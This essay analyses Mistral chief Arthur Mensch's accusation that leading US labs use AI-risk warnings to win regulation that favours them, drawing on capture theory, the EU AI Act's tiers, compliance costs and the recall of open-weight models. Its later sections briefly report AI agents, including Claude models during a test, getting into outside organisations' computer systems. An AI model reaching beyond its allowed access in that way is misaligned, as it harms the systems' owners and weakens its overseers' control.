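# Arthur Mensch's charge that leading AI labs use fears of AI risk to win favourable regulation

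## Arthur Mensch, Mistral and the meaning of regulatory capture

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of spreading fear of AI to win regulation that would stop competitors from catching up. The heads of these two American companies, which make ChatGPT and Claude respectively, have warned publicly that increasingly powerful AI is dangerous. Mensch has argued since 2023 that rules aimed at AI models favour the biggest developers. In 2026 he added the accusation about motive, which franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported in June under his phrase "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear.

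The accusation combines a claim about the effects of certain rules with a claim about why certain companies want them, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Mensch and his company

Mensch, who is 34, grew up near Paris and went through two elite French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, before joining Google DeepMind in his late twenties. He left at 30. In April 2023 he founded Mistral with Timothée Lacroix, a friend from his student days, and Guillaume Lample, who came from Meta, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

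Mistral became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic normally sends prompts to a model on the company's own servers, while the user of an open-weight model has the model itself, as Goldman (2025) explains in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*. Mistral also sells proprietary models, and when it put several of them on Microsoft's cloud in 2024, critics complained that it had abandoned its principles. Like almost every open-weight developer, it keeps its training data private. Much of its business is now in building custom systems for individual companies and providing computing capacity for training and running models. In May 2026 Mensch told French lawmakers that Mistral had 1,000 employees, up from 200 a little over a year before, and a revenue target of €1 billion for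 the end of 2026, French Tech Journal reported. About 40% of revenue comes from outside Europe.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Mistral is still small next to the American labs. The Next Web put Anthropic's value at roughly $965 billion when Mistral's was about €11.7 billion. On that figure, Anthropic was worth about seventy times as much as Mistral before the round and about forty times as much after it. By March 2025 OpenAI had raised $18 billion, with another $40 billion expected from SoftBank, while Mistral had raised $1 billion in total.

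Mistral received the new capital on 8 September, according to Soufi's profile *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA* (2026). A week later, Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) carried a statement in which Mistral accused others in the industry of exploiting the moment to strengthen their market position. Mensch admits that his company does not yet have the best language models, and it raised the money partly to train more powerful ones. A rule that made frontier models more expensive to develop would hinder that plan, so Mensch has a stake in the debate, as do the people he accuses.

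### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes public rules or regulators to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Mensch does not appear to have used the phrase himself, in English or in French. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, applied it in September 2026 to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, quoted Kersting alongside Mistral's statement, which in effect described capture by accusing "some incumbents" of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors".

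The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler and his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. (Stigler did not use the phrase there either, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One common view at the time was instead that governments regulate to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are either a side effect of pursuing some social goal or an occasional perversion of regulation's purpose.

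Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry could use its influence to ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so keeping them out is often worth more. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he cited examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut entry into commercial banking by 60%. Would-be truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

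Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they are many and badly informed, and each loses only a little. The producers are few and have a lot at stake, so they organise. ProMarket (2021) notes that Stigler took that part of the argument from another economist, Mancur Olson.

One of Stigler's cases shows why it is risky to infer motives from a rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, which gave states a public reason for a limit, but they also took freight from the railways, which had a commercial interest in one. Stigler compared the states and found that the limits on four-wheel trucks were tighter where the roads were poor, and also where the average rail haul was short, which is where trucks competed best. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it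 served two or more and so competed with the train. The laws reflected both concern for the roads and the interests of the railways.

Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, a criticism also made in another ProMarket essay, and his theory fits Mensch's case imperfectly. Stigler mostly wrote about conflicts between an industry and its customers or a rival industry, whereas Mensch describes a split within one industry, between the leading firms and those trying to catch up. Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which complicates Mensch's charge. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Lobbying over AI could likewise lead to exemptions for smaller developers, though whether it has done so depends on the wording of particular laws.

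Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe capture in AI policy as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. By that definition, industry influence amounts to capture only if it leaves the public worse off, a condition that accusations of capture tend to skip. If AI models could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, a costly rule drafted with OpenAI's help might still leave the public better off. So nobody can settle whether a rule is a case of capture without some view of how large the risks are.

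### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named the mixed case in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because they shut legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer.

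Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the public had a real worry, such as alcohol, and the remedy happened to move money from one group to another. He did not claim to have discovered anything new, and noted that London's weavers got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London standard. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", though by then others had used it to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

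Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists is too simple here because it treats the two groups as separate people, while an AI lab can contain both. A researcher may fear the dangers of the next model while a colleague in finance sees that a strict testing rule would be hard on smaller competitors. The company then backs the rule for both reasons, but its public statement will mention only safety. Its commercial motive doesn't settle whether the safety concerns are justified.

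A hypothetical rule helps to separate some claims that arguments about capture often confuse. Suppose every new AI model had to pass an outside audit costing €5 million. For Mistral, each audit would cost half a percent of the annual revenue it hopes to reach, while a company many times its size would hardly notice the cost. The rule would favour incumbents (the firms already at the top of the market) even if a civil servant had thought of it and no lab had asked for it. If a large lab lobbied for the audit, that alone would not show its motive. It might want protection from competitors, think that unaudited models are dangerous, or both. An accusation of bad faith makes the further claim that the lab is citing dangers it does not believe in, or hiding what it wants the rule for.

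Compliance costs can show that a rule favours some companies over others, and lobbying records can show who pushed for it. Bad faith is much harder to prove, because it takes something like internal documents, or conduct that would make no sense if the labs believed what they say about AI risk.

The fact that someone profits from a warning is weak evidence against it, as Mensch's own record shows. At the May hearing he told the lawmakers that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become permanently dependent on American technology. This was also a sales pitch for Mistral, but the danger was real. A month later the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and Mensch told Nolan the episode was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about".

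### Rules on models and rules on uses

Mensch objects in particular to model-level rules, which put duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever people later do with it. One example is a requirement to test a model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. Application-level rules apply to a product or use built with a model. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants might have to check it for discrimination, whichever model it uses. Mensch wants the law to concentrate on uses. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, Mensch compared regulating models to regulating the C programming language because someone might write malware in it. In Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (2025), he judged the European rules tolerable, though too focused on the technology.

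The comparison with C holds only if a model, like a programming language, does little until a person uses it for something. Someone who thinks a model can supply most of the expertise for an attack will want to impose duties on its developer, because it is late to start regulating use once a malicious user has the model.

Licensing is a stricter form of model-level rule. A developer would need official permission before training or releasing a model, much as an American airline once needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly a trunk route. This is the form closest to Stigler's examples, since whoever issues the permits directly controls who can enter the market.

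Anyone can keep and alter a copy of a model with open weights, such as Mixtral 8x7B, an early Mistral model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. A legal duty to monitor or recall a model would therefore cost a closed developer some money but might be impossible for an open one to meet. Mensch's side can argue that such a duty effectively bans open models, while a regulator worried about extreme risks can argue that the duty is needed because nobody can take an open model back.

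### The charge as four premises

Mensch has made parts of his case at different times, against different proposals. The argument below is a reconstruction and does not use his wording.

1. The large labs exaggerate the extreme risks of AI, such as mass-casualty weapons and human extinction.
2. They use those risks to argue for rules on models.
3. Such rules burden challengers and open-weight developers most.
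4. That burden is the purpose of the rules the labs ask for.

"Exaggerate" in premise 1 can mean claiming more danger than the evidence supports, or more than the lab's own leaders believe. Only the second is dishonest, and a lab that is sincerely wrong about extinction gives no support to premise 4. Mensch also sees risks in AI. In an interview covered by Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, he warned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, "can go and do things that you do not expect", and added that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. In the same interview he called the American safety debate a cover for his competitors' negligence. That complaint is different from regulatory capture and somewhat in tension with it, because negligence with dangerous systems is usually an argument for regulating the companies that build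 them.

Premise 2 is mostly a matter of public record, though each proposal needs to be read separately. Amodei's plan of September 2026, for instance, combined support for legislation with voluntary coordination between the labs and an antitrust waiver. The waiver would be a favour from the state, letting the labs cooperate in ways that competition law otherwise forbids, but it would not regulate models.

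Premise 3 can be true even if premise 4 is false. The €5 million audit is a greater burden on a small developer whatever its supporters intended, and a lab that lobbied for it purely out of fear would still have put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The reverse is also possible. A lab might set out to hurt its competitors and end up with a law that exempts them, just as the smallest oil refiners were exempted.

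Premise 4 also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version appears in franceinfo's summary of Mensch's view, which says the American labs want regulation "simplement" (simply) to keep others from catching up. That leaves no room for a lab that is frightened of its own technology and also pleased to see competitors slowed down, the combination Yandle's theory would predict. The weak version, that hindering competitors is one purpose among several, is easier to believe and much less damning. The difference may not matter much to a legislator. Anyone who accepts premise 3 already has a reason to look for a cheaper test or an exemption for small developers, without having to decide what Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately believes.

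## Where Mensch made the charge and which proposals he targeted

In 2023 Mensch argued about how AI rules would affect companies like his. By 2026 he was questioning why his competitors wanted rules, and that September he accused some of them of negligence. Mistral has also issued statements, which do not always match what Mensch has said in person.

### Licensing and the EU AI Act, 2023

The best-known request for regulation by the head of an AI lab came a month after Mensch founded Mistral. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away from developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself, and audits by outside experts. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or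 open-source developers. Such licensing would at first have applied to OpenAI and a few other large labs, and to Mistral only once it came close to the frontier.

Mensch does not mention licensing in any of the remarks below, so his view of Altman's proposal has to be inferred. TIME, which interviewed him in May 2024, reported that he opposes limits on developers freely sharing what they make. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he told the magazine. He therefore probably would not want an agency deciding who may publish a model.

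The EU's AI Act drew Mensch into politics. In spring 2024 he told the investor Elad Gil that Mistral "had to speak up" because of "a big movement against open source AI" the previous October, according to Gil's published transcript, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. In October 2023 the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating the Act. The European Parliament and Spain, which chaired the member states' side of the talks, had proposed a tiered system with stricter duties for "high-impact" foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Bareis (2023) recounts that the talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models.

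Mensch's statement against the proposal appeared within a week. In the passage that Willison quoted on 16 November, he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He proposed instead that governments do what they already do about malicious software, which is to ban it and strengthen the networks it attacks. He described a foundation model as a more abstract way of programming a computer than the C language, and concluded that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". The passage names no company and contains no argument about competition. Its claim is about what a model is, so whether it is true doesn't depend on whether Mistral has competitors.

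Mistral made the argument about competitors in its lobbying. According to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, Mistral reportedly led the effort against the tiers and complained that convoluted bureaucracy would put European start-ups at a disadvantage. Euractiv reported at the time that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who lobbied for Mistral, argued that the Act could kill the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that tiers were a fair compromise, since small models would carry a lighter burden than the largest ones. It also warned against abandoning rules for the biggest developers to protect one or two national favourites.

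The institute had a point, because tiers are a standard remedy for a rule that weighs too heavily on small firms, and Mistral was a small firm in November 2023. Mensch told Gil that it had trained its first model, Mistral 7B, in about four months on some 500 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That model was unlikely to fall into the "high-impact" tier. Mistral's complaint makes more sense if the company intended to reach that tier and did not want to face heavy paperwork there.

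### An army of lawyers, 2024 and 2025

Mensch spoke more directly about large companies on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint. The episode, *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*, dates from the first half of 2024. By then the EU had settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has extra duties. According to an automatic summary on TubeGraph, Mensch called rules of this type an "ill-directed burden" and said that direct regulation of the technology favours large players, who can deploy "an army of lawyers". The quoted phrases may not be his exact words.

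The lawyers in this argument are there to influence regulators and the bodies that write technical standards, as well as to fill in forms, so the argument differs from the one about compliance costs. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities might be cheap to meet, but someone still has to decide which tests count and what score is a pass. If the largest labs can send twenty people to those meetings and a start-up can send one, the standard may end up describing what the largest labs already do. This is closer to Stigler's theory than anything in the 2023 statement, but Mensch was describing an advantage that big companies have, not yet accusing them of inventing dangers to obtain it.

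He conceded that the new duties were manageable for Mistral because it already tested and documented its models, but he objected that they did nothing to make products safe. According to a second TubeGraph summary, he blamed lobbying for the thresholds, which had replaced an earlier draft he preferred. The summary does not record whose lobbying he meant, and Mistral had been lobbying too.

Mensch wanted regulators to put pressure on application makers instead of setting thresholds. A company selling an AI product would have to show that it works as intended, so it would look for models that are easy to control and check, and developers would compete to supply them. Mensch called this "second order pressure", according to TubeGraph's summary, and suggested giving application makers better tools for evaluating what they build.

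The mechanism is plausible for harms that a customer will notice. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool wants it to be accurate and will drop a supplier whose model gives false answers. The mechanism is much less plausible for extreme risks, because no hospital will pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen when the hospital gains almost nothing from the refusal. So Mensch's preferred form of regulation works only if the extreme risks are small or something else deals with them.

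In 2024 Mensch thought the risks were small. He complained to Gil that people were merging several different conversations. He said existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it, and that the idea that language models would help make bioweapons was also "lacking evidence". He thought the important problems were controlling what a deployed model says, handling its biases and evaluating it. He found cloned voices and deepfakes "very concerning", and said that Mistral had avoided them by sticking to text. Misinformation worried him less, because propagandists usually find it harder to spread a false story than to write one.

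This is an argument about evidence. Mensch did not suggest to Gil that anyone was raising these dangers in bad faith.

Mensch's opposition to the AI Act had softened further by March 2025. In remarks that Bertuzzi reported, he said the law might have been premature but was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about the fragmented European market and whether European companies had the ambition to adopt AI. Sixteen months earlier, Mistral's side had warned that the Act could kill the company. The text had changed since then, and companies often exaggerate while a law can still be amended. Even so, Mensch's later comments are some of the better evidence that the European rules did not do to Mistral what its lobbyist had feared.

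### Distraction and monopoly, February to August 2026

The argument about motives began at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Altman raised the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear sites. He said that "true superintelligence" could appear within "a couple of years" and that countries would need to coordinate. He and two colleagues had proposed something similar in an OpenAI post in May 2023. Their proposal included inspections and audits for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and exempted companies and open-source projects below it. A few weeks before the summit, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of advanced AI, including its use to make biological weapons.

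Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about these warnings on 20 February. He replied, "These are mostly distraction tactics" (Le Monde, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said the extreme risks were "still science fiction" and the speeches about them were "largely diversions, very deliberately crafted". He said the real danger in the near future was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", and that the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools capable of such influence. He had previously warned that an "information oligopoly" of assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, could become instruments of "thought control".

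Two years earlier he had told Gil that misinformation was limited by distribution. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people consult every day, is a means of distribution and already has the readers a forged article would have to find.

The larger change was in how Mensch described the people giving the warnings. In 2024 he said they lacked evidence, but in New Delhi he accused them of deliberately misleading the public. He said the labs talk about superintelligence to draw attention away from their influence over voters. This motive differs from regulatory capture, because the labs would gain less regulation of what they do today. It also fits poorly with Altman's proposal for a new international agency. The two could be reconciled if a lab prefers inspections for a future danger to rules about its present product. Mensch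 did not spell this out, and in the published passages he said nothing about rules that would keep competitors out.

Influence over voters is also a convenient danger for Mistral to emphasise. Mistral sells mostly to companies and governments, and its chatbot has a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, so rules on political influence through assistants would fall mainly on its American competitors. This doesn't make Mensch wrong about the danger, but when he criticises Altman he asks who gains from the risk a person chooses to talk about, and in this case Mensch's own company would gain.

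On 12 May Mensch spent about 90 minutes before the French National Assembly's inquiry into digital sovereignty. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* concentrates on his economic argument. Mensch said that cloud computing now meant AI, and that Europe could not rebuild a cloud industry by starting with storage and other services that earn little. He said a company with neither volume nor margin would never reach scale. He also accused Europeans of believing an American story about their own decline. The testimony explains why the accusation he made the following month mattered so much to him. If Europe has two years to catch up, as he told the lawmakers, a rule that delays a challenger by a year could decide the outcome, even if the challenger can easily afford to comply.

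Mensch made the full charge on 10 June, when franceinfo reported his attack on the "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) of his American competitors. The headline opens with "solidifier des monopoles" (to solidify monopolies), a purpose missing from the version he gave in New Delhi. The charge is now that the labs use fear to obtain regulation meant to stop others from catching up. The article's summary names OpenAI and Anthropic but no bill or specific rule. That makes the accusation hard to test, because the labs have supported some measures that would cost a small developer a lot and others that would exempt it.

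In August, the American debate returned to licensing, though Mensch was not involved. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, said that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach to regulation, and its habit of talking about risk, in a long post on X. He was responding to comments by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Fortune, 2026). Mensch's accusation was therefore familiar in Washington before the events of September made it topical.

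### Amodei's essay and Mistral's reply, September 2026

In September Amodei published an online essay asking AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He argued that AI was moving faster than governments could regulate it, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", and do so "in parallel with the regulatory route". Under his proposal, as Loeve and colleagues describe it, leading developers would coordinate on safety standards and accept evaluators permanently embedded in their companies to monitor whether they met those standards. Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that the leading developers could work on safety measures together.

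If only the leading labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed down, Mistral could narrow the gap by continuing at its current pace. The proposal threatens Mistral only if the slower pace also binds the companies behind, for instance because a government writes it into law. The waiver gives Mensch better grounds for suspicion, because it would let a few leading labs agree on what counts as safe. A company left out of that agreement might later have to meet their standard to sell to a government or a bank. The big companies would no longer need an army of lawyers to persuade a standards body, because they would be setting the standard themselves.

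Mensch posted his own response on X on Monday 14 September, and AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) quotes it in Portuguese. In that version, he tells companies not to slow down in designing and building their own AI models and systems, and promises that there will be no apocalypse for them if they don't slow down. It reads as a joke at Amodei's expense and as advice to potential customers. The quoted text contains nothing about regulation or monopolies.

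Mistral made the accusation a day later, in a company statement about incumbents seeking rules that favour them. It named no companies, but it probably meant OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had announced the same day that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. The statement was more careful than Mensch's wording in June. It accused "some" companies of using the moment, which is compatible with the danger being real, whereas "marketing de la peur" suggests that companies are selling fear itself.

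The rest of the statement, which AFP reported more fully than Reuters, was similar. Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors once they have access to tools and some freedom to carry out tasks. It said that careless deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences in recent months, and that safe use requires suitable computing infrastructure, proper oversight and a strict separation of access rights. Mistral sells help with most of these, but it had stopped treating the risks of AI as a distraction, at least for agents. According to Loeve and colleagues, it noted that the risks had been clear for months.

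On 29 September, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) reproduces much of CNBC's report. In the quoted remarks, he names no company or proposal. He was speaking a day after OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, as Constantin noted. Over the summer, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had also got into outside computer systems. Mensch said in the same interview that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close it "very significantly". Mistral had no plans to slow down. Ten days later, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported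 that he was still playing down the apocalyptic risks and promising to catch up within months.

Covering up negligence is a third motive, after distracting from political influence and excluding competitors. A company could have all three, but they predict different behaviour. A lab hiding its carelessness should be wary of outside evaluators watching it work, and Amodei had just proposed to embed them permanently. If the aim is to shut out competitors, a lab might welcome evaluators as long as everyone else had to have them too.

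The new accusation also fits poorly with the position Mensch took in 2023. A C program does what its code tells it to, and the danger comes from whoever wrote or ran it. But Mensch's warning to CNBC that agents with many tools can act unexpectedly is a claim about how the systems behave. He can still hold that the duty belongs to whoever deploys the agent, and the remedies in Mistral's statement fit that view. But some of the incidents happened while a developer was testing its own model, before any customer had built a product with it. In July, for example, Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations during a test. A law that covered only applications could easily miss that kind of negligence. Covering it would probably require a duty on the developer, the kind of rule Mensch has opposed since 2023.

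## Whether rules on AI models favour the largest labs

A rule on AI models could favour the largest labs in several ways. It may cost every developer the same amount, whatever its size, or depend on technical standards that the largest labs helped to write. It may require something that only developers of closed models can do, or let the leading labs set safety standards among themselves. How much this matters to a company like Mistral depends on the details of laws such as the EU's AI Act.

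### The AI Act's two tiers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. As a rough guide, they cover any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) that can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

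Developers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, have additional duties. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

A common rule of thumb turns that number into a size of model:

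training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25).

Mistral's newest model, Large 4, probably crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, so by this formula it would need about 34 trillion tokens to get there. The total can also be estimated from the hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, for roughly two months according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. To reach 10^25 in that time, each chip had to average about 5 × 10^14 operations a second,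 which is around a fifth of its theoretical peak at 16-bit precision and less than large training runs usually achieve.

When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models were above it (*What's Missing from the EU AI Act*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster that its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, described as "a fraction of what all the competitors use" in an interview for Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). The threshold once separated the leading labs from everyone else, but a challenger's model is now probably above it too. The Commission can change the threshold, and the Act obliges it to do so when technology makes that necessary.

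A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it does not belong in the class. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that the class is for models with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that benchmark scores count as evidence. This option is useful to companies that are behind. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral's Large 4 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. But the developer has to prove its case, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and planned safeguards do not justify an exemption. Mistral would also have to tell the Commission in writing that its flagship is not among the world's most advanced models, which would be awkward while it is trying to sell the model.

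### Fixed costs

If complying with a rule cost every company $10 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion. A firm with revenue of $20 million a year would spend half its annual revenue.

Some of the European duties work like this. Developers of systemic-risk models that follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that each needs enough staff, money and computing power. A small lab has to fill all of these roles too, though with fewer people than a large one.

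The $10 million is hypothetical, and the few published estimates are lower or vaguer. Hacker cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for models of around 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, compliance for a model that cost €100 million to develop would cost €1 million. In December 2023 Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, rated almost every disclosure it proposed for all such models "minimal cost", because developers already had the information. The centre left out the cost of lawyers, which Mensch considers a large part of the problem. It declined to estimate the cost of its stricter tier, but expected the burden to be small compared with the cost of building the model.

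Development cost is a fairer comparison than revenue for a start-up, because it trains its models with investors' money. Mistral's September funding round raised about 300 times the cost of the $10 million programme, so the firm with $20 million in revenue is an extreme case. It would be more plausible if training keeps getting cheaper and the threshold doesn't change. Training Large 4 took about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A $10 million programme would add substantially to a budget of that kind.

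Stanford CRFM, like the Ada Lovelace Institute, supported tiered rules in 2023. The former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid argued that tiers let competitors to the major AI companies "emerge without onerous restrictions". Mensch replied on the Redpoint podcast that the extra duties do nothing to make products safe. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs, instead told Loeve and colleagues that enforcing a gap between big labs and new entrants "on the basis of arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation "at or near the frontier".

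Thresholds protect companies that train small models, but Brooks is right that they do little for a company trying to catch up. It becomes subject to the full set of duties just as it becomes a serious competitor, usually with much less revenue than the leaders. Still, a dangerous capability may be no safer with the fourth company to build it than with the first.

The rules on fines make less allowance for small companies than the duties do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover of €500 million or more, but it rises to 15% for a company with €100 million and 75% for one with €20 million.

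For many of its other fines, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits what small and medium-sized firms can be charged to a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The article on general-purpose models has no such clause, but it sets only maximum fines, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments under the code. The Commission's guidelines also promise "particular consideration" to developers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, so that they could launch on time. This helps newcomers, but it depends on the Commission's discretion.

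### Influence over technical standards

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much reduction is enough. For now, the code of practice provides that detail. European technical standards are due to replace it, and they will carry more legal weight, because a company that meets them is legally presumed to have complied, while following the code is only a way to demonstrate compliance.

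This makes the drafting of standards more important, and Mensch expects the largest labs to have the advantage there. A company whose methods differ from the standard must change or justify them. Even though the code is voluntary, a developer that doesn't follow it has to explain how its own measures compare and can expect more requests for information. Stanford CRFM, which supported rules on models, shared some of Mensch's worry. It advised lawmakers to be careful about leaving thresholds to standards bodies, since "a small cadre of industry actors" might dominate the process.

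The code is weak evidence of such dominance. Independent experts drafted it after consulting many interested parties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists small European developers among the signatories, as well as Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The signatories have a joint taskforce, but an official from the Commission's AI Office chairs it. A similar process for the technical standards would leave the big labs with little advantage beyond having more staff.

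### Recall and monitoring of open models

A small developer that can hire a compliance officer still has no way to recall weights it has published. The Act's exemption for open-source models addresses a different problem. Below the systemic-risk threshold, their developers do not have to document the models for authorities or for companies that build on them, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models above the threshold.

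Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with open weights does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) almost certainly fails this test because it withholds all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. Mistral was also planning a custom licence for Large 4, according to Franzen. When Mistral misses out on the exemption because it wants large customers to pay, the Act treats it much like any other company that sells a model.

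The duties that apply after release are harder to meet. The Commission can ask a developer to recall a model from the market, and developers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing the risks while those models are in use. Stock told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, after the US order that cut off Mythos in June. If the Commission ordered a recall of Large 4, Mistral could take it off its own services and ask Hugging Face, which hosts the files, to remove them, but copies already downloaded would still work.

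Modified copies are another difficulty. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, and Hacker notes that people can do it quite easily, even by accident. Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure describes the version it released. Mistral keeps the developer's duties even though a modified version it has never seen may cause the trouble.

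Stanford CRFM suggested requiring companies to declare which models their products use, as scientists cite papers, so that anyone could follow the spread of an open model. This would be only a partial remedy, because it would work for honest companies but not for criminals. Hacker went much further, wanting to forbid fully open releases above a certain level of performance, perhaps as low as 10^23 FLOP, and allow access only through the developer's servers. The Commission associates that amount of compute with models of about one billion parameters, a thousandth of Large 4's total. Hacker accepted that open models are a counterweight to monopoly but thought the risks of powerful ones outweighed the benefits.

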